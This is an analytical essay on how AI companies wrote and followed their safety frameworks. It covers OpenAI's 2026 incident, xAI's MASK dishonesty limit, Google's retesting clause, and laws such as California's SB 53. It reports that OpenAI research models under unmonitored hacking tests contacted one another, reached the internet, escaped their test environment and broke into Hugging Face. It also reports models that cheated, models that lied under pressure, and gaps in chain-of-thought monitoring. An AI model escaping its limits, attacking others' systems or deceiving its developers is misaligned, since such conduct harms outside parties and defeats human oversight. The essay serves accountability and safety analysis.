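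OpenAI described its own responsibility in two different ways on the same day. Its technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said that they "should have". The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* treats the difference as important, and it is, because only the second version admits a mistake. The post also expresses bafflement that people saw models messaging one another and using the internet but didn't act.

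### Protections switched off for the test

OpenAI had deliberately run the test without some of its usual protections. Testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, so the framework calls for a version that hardly ever refuses. METR rightly treats full elicitation as part of a good policy, but this elicitation also makes the test more dangerous.

Unlike a refusal, a monitor can watch the model and alert staff without stopping it from attempting the task. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had considered the work it monitored to be the riskiest, since models there could combine advanced abilities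 with access to tools and sensitive systems. Isolated tests presumably seemed safer, but they were safe only while the isolation held, and OpenAI had not yet measured how well the models taking them could break out.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after its investigators had studied the incident closely and improved their ability to detect such behaviour. An alert is also useful only if people act on it, and the 27 June alert had led responders to the right test.

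The testers could have reduced the danger more simply by removing the tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, or by giving models less time to work on them, although they would then have learned less about the models' maximum ability. There were 198 such tasks out of 898, and the test's creators think some may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that models discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that models which got stuck and kept working tended to try increasingly forbidden methods. It is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken.

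### What the framework required inside the company

The framework didn't clearly forbid running such a test without monitors. It covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they go well beyond what earlier models could do. It also lets OpenAI bring a model under the framework during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk. But it leaves "large-scale internal deployment" undefined. A model taking a test is running inside the company, but no one is relying on its work, so a tester could reasonably have thought the clause on misalignment didn't apply. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, but only after someone notices that they are doubtful.

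By July, both readings of OpenAI's condition about autonomy would probably have required safeguards, if a test counts as large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, and the models in the incident reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

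If OpenAI had adopted the stricter reading in February, it might have helped prevent the break-in, because it would have required a report on how a model could do harm from inside the company. The framework's examples of suitable safeguards include a second AI that supervises a model's actions, so the report's writer would have had a reason to ask where OpenAI's monitors didn't run and might have found the gap. But Anthropic wrote a similar report in 2025 and still overlooked the platforms its contractors used.

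Johnston and Calvin also thought the models had reached Critical, the framework's upper level. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. A model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed models could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to that definition.

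There are reasons for doubt, however. Many copies of the models shared their discoveries, so it's hard to tell what one could have done alone. They also used passwords that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public. Johnston pointed out that another criterion for the Critical rating, finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", is too vague to settle the matter. OpenAI didn't directly answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It later said that Astra, which took no part in the incident, was the first model it had rated Critical, so it evidently hadn't given the research model that rating.

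### A missing rule, missing authority or no reason to worry

Several people could have stopped the tests. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under the framework, and the board can reverse those decisions. If a danger develops suddenly, the Safety Advisory Group can deal with it urgently, and its chair should work with the leaders on an immediate response. OpenAI's technical timeline records no use of this procedure before 20 July. But all these people were not directly involved in the tests and depended on others to tell them about the danger.

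The staff closest to the tests seem to have had enough practical authority to act. On 5 July they took offline a service that many research projects used. On 19 July they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert, before anyone had connected them with Hugging Face. The decision on 27 June was a judgment that stopping was unnecessary, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a manager overruled someone who wanted to stop. But this is the company's own account, and people sometimes don't ask for what they expect a manager to refuse. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart, so this was probably unclear before, particularly for restarts.

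Staff had a rule that these models should not reach the internet or contact one another in many of the tasks. But in May they had no rule for when to stop the training and whom to call if the models did so. OpenAI is now writing fixed triggers for these steps, based on how serious the behaviour is.

The best-supported explanation is that people saw the signs but had no strong reason to read them as warnings. In a hacking test, signs of hacking can look like the test working. Staff were also used to models cheating, which OpenAI describes as a common problem that it constantly patches. NASA's engineers had similarly become used to damaged seals before the loss of Challenger. Each group at OpenAI could find an ordinary explanation for its part of the evidence. Security staff saw vulnerable software, while researchers who study misalignment might have seen models that kept evading their limits.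 Like the engineers and assemblers at EquipCo, they needed one another's knowledge and had no reliable way of sharing it.

This is a reason to have a firm rule at exactly this point. An on-call engineer can't be expected to recognise a kind of behaviour that hardly anyone has seen before, and the people who could recognise it may be asleep or in another department. A rule that any unauthorised internet access pauses the run doesn't depend on anyone recognising the behaviour. Pausing a test for a day is a small disruption compared with delaying a release, so the usual objection to rigid rules is weak here.

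### The pause and the Critical rating

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. The extra monitoring it introduced adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. These measures are a substantial burden for a company in a close race, but the incident is enough to explain them without the framework.

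The framework had a clearer effect on OpenAI's handling of Astra. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which the model acts through tools. As with GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability, OpenAI acted before it was sure of the rating. It had disclosed the security incident less than three weeks earlier and might well have taken similar steps anyway, but the threshold gave it a clear point at which to act.

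On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" depends on how strictly one reads it. Work on Astra that met the new controls continued throughout August. OpenAI can argue that the promise applied only until it specified suitable safeguards, which it did within weeks. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it didn't do so. It therefore had to decide what a Critical standard required when it already had a finished or nearly finished model. The resulting safeguards may be good, but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have set a higher standard a year earlier.

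OpenAI did publish some evidence from experiments in which it gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for these targets in 56 per cent of tests designed to resemble the original one, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had built the tests from the incident and was training its newer models against the same kinds of behaviour, so the result is good evidence that Astra won't repeat July's mistakes but weaker evidence that it will avoid new ones.

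### Rules for the next warning

OpenAI has reversed the assumption that its on-call staff made in June. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams together. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders on 27 June had confirmed what the models were doing, so they could hardly have dismissed the alert under this procedure. The procedure also brings people with different knowledge together to discuss the alert.

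Alert review could still become a formality. If most alerts are harmless, tired staff may learn to clear them within the half hour, much as nurses in Copenhagen ticked items that nobody had discussed. OpenAI could publish how many severe alerts it receives and how often staff pause the work, so outsiders could notice if the pauses stopped.

OpenAI also plans to specify who approves a restart. This matters at least as much as the power to stop, because in July the tests resumed two days after staff found that someone had taken control of the software service. The models were back on the internet the day after that.

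The framework has changed more slowly. In February, OpenAI promised to clarify the disputed clause, having already committed to reviewing the whole document at least once a year. In August, it promised a revision that would cover training as well as deployment. But when it rated Astra in September, it still used the April 2025 definitions, so a clause it considered ambiguous had stayed in force for at least half a year. Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds twice as its models approached them.

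It is also unclear who will do the testing under a revised framework. If OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which it denies, it broke up its group of specialists in severe risks in the month it most needed them. Even if the team remains, OpenAI should be able to show who its experts are, because its safety policy depends on their judgment.

The September 2026 guidelines, which call for a structured safety argument before OpenAI continues a frontier training run, address some of what went wrong. The first warnings appeared during training. If the guidelines had been in force in June, someone writing the dissenting report they require could have cited those warnings to argue that the models were escaping their limits. Senior leaders could then have vetoed the run.

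Other parts would have helped less. A run stops automatically only if no one acknowledges a severe alert in time, but on 27 June staff responded to the alert and decided to continue. The break-in began in an evaluation, which guidelines for training runs don't clearly cover. A dissenting author can use only the evidence she knows about, so she would need the on-call team's records and a way to hear from teams like the one that noticed the message board in May.

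## A numeric limit at xAI and a retesting rule at Google

OpenAI could call its disputed safeguard ambiguous, but two other companies wrote rules that look more precise. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and developer of the Grok models, set a maximum score on a public honesty test. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update makes a model significantly more capable. The Midas Project still concluded that xAI had ignored its rule and that Google had evaded its own.

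### What the honesty test measures

xAI (2025) set the limit in its Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August. To deploy a system, xAI required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model still says what it believes when a prompt pressures it to lie.

Suppose a prompt tells the model to sell a useless cold remedy, and a customer asks whether it works. The testers record the answer, then ask the model about the remedy in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. The sales answer counts as a lie if the model's belief is consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts it. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions the model answers with a lie.

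The method separates lying from ignorance, since a model that believes in the remedy isn't lying. A model can also lower its score by dodging the question. Every question applies pressure, so a rate of 49 per cent doesn't mean that a model lies in half of its ordinary conversations.

xAI chose the test because it thinks deceptive models may be harder to control. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This is a strong objection. A model that lies for a salesman is mostly doing what the prompt asks, while a model with dangerous goals of its own could tell the truth about cold remedies every time. xAI also acknowledged that models may behave differently if they recognise a test, and it didn't explain why it drew the line at one in two.

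### Scores above and below the limit

xAI's own model cards, its reports on each model's testing, contain these scores from 2025.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September | 63% | No |
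| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November | 46% | Yes |

Gallagher reports that xAI justified releasing Grok Code Fast 1 by saying that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) confirms the score but gives a slightly different explanation, which doesn't mention the limit. xAI wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, yet it had run the test because customers could use the model that way. xAI suggested that its safety training, which taught the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent, might be partly responsible for the score.

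xAI did write in its framework that the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. Its example was giving a model with hacking skills to trusted defenders, which is very different from selling a coding model to developers in general. xAI could still have argued that the exception applied, but it would have had to say what the benefits were.

Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is a greater risk when the model acts on its own, as coding models do. That is reasonable, but xAI ran MASK without the tools a coding model normally uses, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model would, for instance, falsely report that it had fixed a bug. xAI could have answered this objection by testing the model's honesty in coding work.

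The limit probably had little influence on the decision to release the model. According to xAI's announcement, the company had quietly released it the week before under the codename "sonic", so developers were using it at about the time xAI published the limit.

Grok 4 Fast is arguably a clearer breach, though Gallagher doesn't discuss it. It was a general-purpose model, so xAI couldn't say it was only for coding. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a short instruction to be truthful cut the dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 per cent without reasoning. In the mode without reasoning, the rate was over the limit even with the instruction. xAI released both modes and advised developers who particularly needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

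The card also contradicts itself. In one paragraph xAI says it has built an honesty instruction into Grok 4 Fast, and in a later one it says the deployed model has no such instruction. The first statement matches a sentence in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) almost word for word, so someone probably copied it from there. xAI had listed such instructions in its framework among its safeguards against deception. Careful reviewers would have noticed the missing safeguard, as they would have noticed the Nimrod's missing fire suppression system.

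### What 49 per cent can show

Gallagher calls Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49 per cent an honesty rate, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives it as the dishonesty rate. The difference matters because xAI's limit applies to dishonesty, and 49 per cent is just under it.

The score is good evidence that the model lies often under this kind of pressure, but only weak evidence that its true rate is below the limit. If the 1,000 questions are a fair sample of situations in which a model might lie, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true rate could be from 46 to 52 per cent. A model that lies 49 per cent of the time is also not noticeably safer than one that lies 51 per cent of the time.

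There is better evidence that Grok 4.1 was less honest than Grok 4. The gap between 43 and 49 per cent is larger than chance would usually produce with this many questions, though the two models may have had different standing instructions. xAI nevertheless wrote that honesty training had reduced how often Grok 4.1 lied. It may have been comparing the model with itself before that training, but it gave no figure for the earlier version. Under xAI's limit, each release could lie more often than the last and still comply, as long as the rate stayed below 50 per cent.

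A score just under the limit also doesn't show how xAI reached it. xAI might have trained the model until it passed, or tried several sets of instructions and reported the best result. There is no evidence that it did either, and the model may have scored 49 per cent without them. To settle the question, xAI would have to publish the scores of earlier versions and repeated runs.

The figures depend on choices and mistakes that outsiders can't see. In the same card, xAI admitted that its earlier scores for refusing harmful requests covered only English prompts, although it had described the test as multilingual. xAI deserves credit for the correction, but nobody reading the earlier cards could have known about the error.

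xAI's other numeric limit was similarly incomplete. The company required its systems to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Grok 4.1's input filter, which screens users' messages, missed 3 per cent of such biology requests, but it missed 20 per cent when testers added text designed to get past it. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit covers disguised requests, which are the ones a determined attacker would send.

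### Google's upgraded Deep Think mode

According to Gallagher, whose account is the source for this dispute, Google promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The rule has no number, so somebody at Google has to decide whether an update qualifies.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

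The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had also run "additional safety evaluations", and that these had shown the upgrade was safe to release. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

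Google's two replies can both be true. Google might have considered the old evaluations sufficient and run more checks anyway. "Safety evaluations" could also mean tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, which don't measure how much it could help a weapons maker. Google might also have finished testing Gemini 3.1 Pro before 12 February and published the results later. In that case it would have kept its promise to evaluate, since the clause as Gallagher quotes it doesn't set a date for publication. But the first reply would still have been misleading about which model people were using.

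The inference about Gemini 3.1 Pro is plausible but rests mainly on timing. Google could confirm or refute it by stating which model Deep Think used and when the additional tests took place.

A score more than twice as high is a material increase in performance in the ordinary sense of the words. Google could object that the comparison is unfair, because part of the gain comes from letting a model think longer. Comparing the upgrade with the previous version of Deep Think would show more clearly what had changed. A high score on abstract puzzles doesn't make a model dangerous, but Google's clause depends on performance, and retesting is meant to find out whether a better model is also more dangerous. Extra thinking time is itself a reason to test, because it may bring out abilities that the ordinary mode doesn't reveal.

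In its first explanation, Google treated the upgrade as a new way of running an old model. A company that classifies a change this way can comply fully with its framework without testing anything. The people who understand an update best are usually those who built it, and they also have a launch date to meet. Even if they classify it honestly, they may be inclined to see it as the same model.

### xAI's move from a number to judgment

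xAI (2025) kept the MASK limit when it rewrote its framework in December to comply with California's new law. It also kept the clause about benefits that might outweigh a benchmark's risks.

xAI then changed the test. *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27 per cent on "a modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. It compares this with 43 per cent for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had published in 2025, so the two scores may come from different versions of the test. Grok 4.20 could also run as several cooperating agents, but xAI published no MASK score for that mode, explaining that the test has to replace the instructions the agents need to work together. That is a reasonable technical reason, but xAI released the mode anyway, and its framework had no alternative measure for a model it couldn't score.

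The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 has neither the MASK limit nor a numeric replacement. xAI (2026) now promises to go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, using "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework refers to risk tiers and safety margins but doesn't define them in figures. xAI will carry out a full assessment at least once a year and can choose to run smaller evaluations at other times, for example after a model update, a serious incident, or a change in use that "materially" increases risk. This rule therefore has much the same weakness as Google's.

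The new wording came shortly before Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent for the model in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and described the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The figure comes from MASK-Rectified, a version of MASK that doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

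This change is sensible, because a model that plays a dishonest salesman at a user's request isn't necessarily deceiving that user. But xAI didn't also publish a score under the old method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new scoring rather than a more honest model. The next model did worse, with a rate of 1.90 per cent in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), a figure that xAI corrected five days after the card's original date. Both rates are very low, but xAI no longer publishes a limit above which it would stop a release.

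Google's retesting clause was still in place when Gallagher wrote about the dispute, in late March 2026 or later. METR's December 2025 survey had covered version 3.0 of the framework. Gallagher doesn't mention any amendment that settles who decides what counts as material.

### Using a number to start a test

The xAI limit did make the company easier to check. xAI had published both figures, so anyone could compare 71.9 with 50 and see the problem. The Midas Project had to question Google twice and still couldn't establish which model Google had released. An overall judgment may be wiser than a poorly chosen limit, but xAI's critics now have much less to compare its decisions with.

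xAI's numeric limit needs more detail. The company should specify in advance which version of the test counts, which instructions the model receives, and whether the model has to pass in every mode. It should also report old and new scores together when it repairs a test. These steps would make the number harder to manipulate, though they wouldn't make MASK a good measure of catastrophic risk.

A numeric threshold may be more useful for deciding when to test a model than when to release it. Google could treat any large gain on a list of well-known benchmarks as material, and require someone outside the product team to approve any exception in writing. A false alarm would lead to some extra testing and perhaps a few days' delay. Companies also like to advertise high scores on reasoning and coding tests, so they would have little incentive to keep these scores low. Google would have to update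 the list regularly, because a model that already scores 84.6 per cent on a test can't make another large gain on it.

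## Frameworks that the law requires companies to follow

xAI risked criticism but no fine when it released a coding model in August 2025 that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties. These laws may lead companies to take their frameworks more seriously, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, because a state can't fine a company for missing a deadline that isn't in its framework.

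### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a year later he signed SB 53, which has neither requirement. Late amendments had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the incidents that companies must report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

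The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, that each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. The developer must then follow its framework, but it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so Hale and colleagues would call this a process rule.

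| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signatories expected to comply from August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | The same, in more detail | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
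| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code, but they must comply with the AI Act that underlies it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show its compliance with the Act another way.

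The code is more specific than SB 53. For example, it recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release. A company sets its own security goal, but the goal must cover threats from insiders and from models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded many insiders from its security standard, a change that would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

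California's fines are small for companies of this size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of revenue, would be $600 million. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, could seek fines for several violations at once, but nobody knows how a court would count them.

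The state laws may not last either. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. In a policy proposal that June, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacted federal rules at least as strong as the proposal's strictest measures.

### An incident the law didn't cover

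OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect, but Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The law covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

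The exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and shouldn't have to report it every time they succeed. But in July the models left the test and attacked another company's computers. Legislators could keep the exclusion for what happens inside a test environment and still require a report whenever a model gets into someone else's systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked California in August to add rules to SB 53.

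Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries give officials some information, but officials still rely on the companies to look for the right dangers.

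No company is known to have been fined under SB 53 so far, although the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaching it, which OpenAI denies. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the summer's break-ins. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing state investigations and of testing its models without adequate safeguards. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. However, unfair-competition law can cover breaches of other statutes, so the case may still involve SB 53.

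Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He also states in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims yet. If the number is right, the state did not get much of the information it wanted through the reporting rule, and Bonta had to seek it by subpoena. If a court accepts that a company deceives the public by describing safeguards it doesn't use, even a voluntary policy could create legal liability.

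### Anthropic's compliance framework and its scaling policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy instead but kept it as a separate, voluntary document.

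| | Responsible Scaling Policy (2026 versions) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Binding under SB 53 |
| Purpose | Set out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be | Comply with SB 53 and other regulations |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
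| Response to danger | Specific plans for each danger, public goals and regular Risk Reports | Tiers of risk and a general approach to safeguards |

Anthropic's legally binding compliance framework covers some dangers that its voluntary scaling policy doesn't. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the scaling policy in February 2026, but SB 53 requires large developers to manage those risks, so the company can't drop them from the compliance framework. The law therefore sets a minimum list of risks that a company has to consider.

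It does much less to determine what the company must do. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the scaling policy and objects that it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. Gallagher writes as a critic of the companies, but her complaint is specific, and Anthropic could answer it by naming a safeguard that one of the tiers requires.

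Anthropic explains in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that its scaling policy will keep describing best practice even where it "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". That is a reasonable aim, since Anthropic revised the policy four times between March and July 2026, and staff may find it easier to improve a document if lawyers don't have to check every sentence for liability.

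If Anthropic's scaling policy had been binding under SB 53, admitting to four of its 2024 lapses could have exposed the company to fines of up to $4 million. Anthropic could have afforded the fines, but its lawyers might well have advised against publishing a list of its violations. They would also have had good reason to remove the testing deadline that the company had missed.

So there is a case for two documents, one that experts can revise freely and another that restrains executives. But the binding document needs firm requirements, such as a ban on releasing a model before testers complete the evaluations the company has named. If Gallagher describes it correctly, Anthropic's version has too few to restrain anybody much.

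The timing strengthens the criticism. In December Anthropic praised SB 53 because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped the implied promise to pause from its scaling policy, a document the law didn't cover. Anthropic explained the change at length, so it wasn't quiet. The law might not have prevented the change even if it had covered the policy, since a company may change its binding framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Even so, the protection Anthropic praised applied only to commitments in the document it had chosen to make binding.

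SB 53 still limits what Anthropic can say in its voluntary reports. Kodama and Chen note that a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can itself violate the law. A Risk Report that honestly described a serious danger and a decision to accept it would probably be lawful, while one that concealed the danger might not be.

### Whether other companies did the same

OpenAI also has two documents, since it kept its Preparedness Framework when it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. TensorFeed, a technology news site, argues that every major lab now has a voluntary policy it can revise at will and a separate one for regulators.

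xAI used its only framework to comply with SB 53, so for six months it had a legal duty to follow the framework's numeric limit on dishonesty, the clearest rule in any of these frameworks. xAI then dropped the limit. It may have wanted to avoid liability, or it may have concluded that the test was a poor measure of risk.

The laws have probably made companies write more. As deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, still thought the documents had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or left unclear who had the authority to decide.

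### Promises too vague to break

A duty to follow a framework means little if nobody can tell what would violate it. Before SB 53 took effect, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, examined this problem in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

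Low scores are unsurprising when a new industry has to meet the standards of much older ones. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
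| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The typical company could triple its score using existing methods. The gap between its current and achievable scores is widest in governance, where it can improve by deciding who is responsible for what.

The study's most important finding for the law is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. A company that promises only to consider pausing can keep its promise by briefly discussing it. None of the twelve companies scored as much as 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Several judge their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

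The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and assigning them involved some subjective judgment. An elaborate document can accompany poor work, as in the Nimrod safety case, and a company with a thin framework might be careful in practice. But a prosecutor has to start from the text, so its wording matters more once it is legally binding. The new laws depend on outsiders using the frameworks to hold companies to account, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management.

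In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024.

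The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of them scored zero.

These figures probably understate how much companies did. Companies hadn't promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the eleven don't mainly develop models, and Apple signed only in July 2024. A high score can also give false comfort, since OpenAI received one about a year and a half before its models broke into Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues can't show how much the promises changed any company's behaviour. Their strongest conclusion is that the White House created no way to find out, and they recommend precise commitments with a public report on how each company met them. SB 53 requires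 more disclosure, but companies still choose how precise to be.

### How employers came to define compliance

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how organisations respond to important but vague laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers had to comply. Employers needed to show good faith, so many of them created equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination rules and complaint procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a survey of 346 organisations, Edelman argued that these measures spread largely because they made employers look law-abiding. They could do this without changing whom an employer hired or promoted.

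Edelman and four colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 for *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They found that judges increasingly treated employers' compliance offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to determine what the law means. Meyer and Rowan had explained why an organisation might adopt a procedure for show, and Edelman added that such a procedure can become the legal standard.

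AI companies were writing safety frameworks before any legislature required them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic praised SB 53 for formalizing practices that responsible companies already followed.

A court may one day have to decide whether an AI company took reasonable care. The company will probably submit its framework as evidence, and a judge with little technical knowledge may compare it with those of competitors. If they are all equally vague, the judge could easily conclude that careful companies have vague frameworks. Courts will also have fewer chances to examine what companies actually did than they had in discrimination cases. Workers who suffered discrimination could sue and describe what had happened to them, but people endangered by a badly tested model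 may never know about it.

Edelman thought that even if an employer created an equal-opportunity office for appearances, its staff could come to believe in its purpose and press the employer to achieve it. AI companies' safety staff could do the same, and a legal duty might give them more leverage.

### What a legal duty gives safety staff

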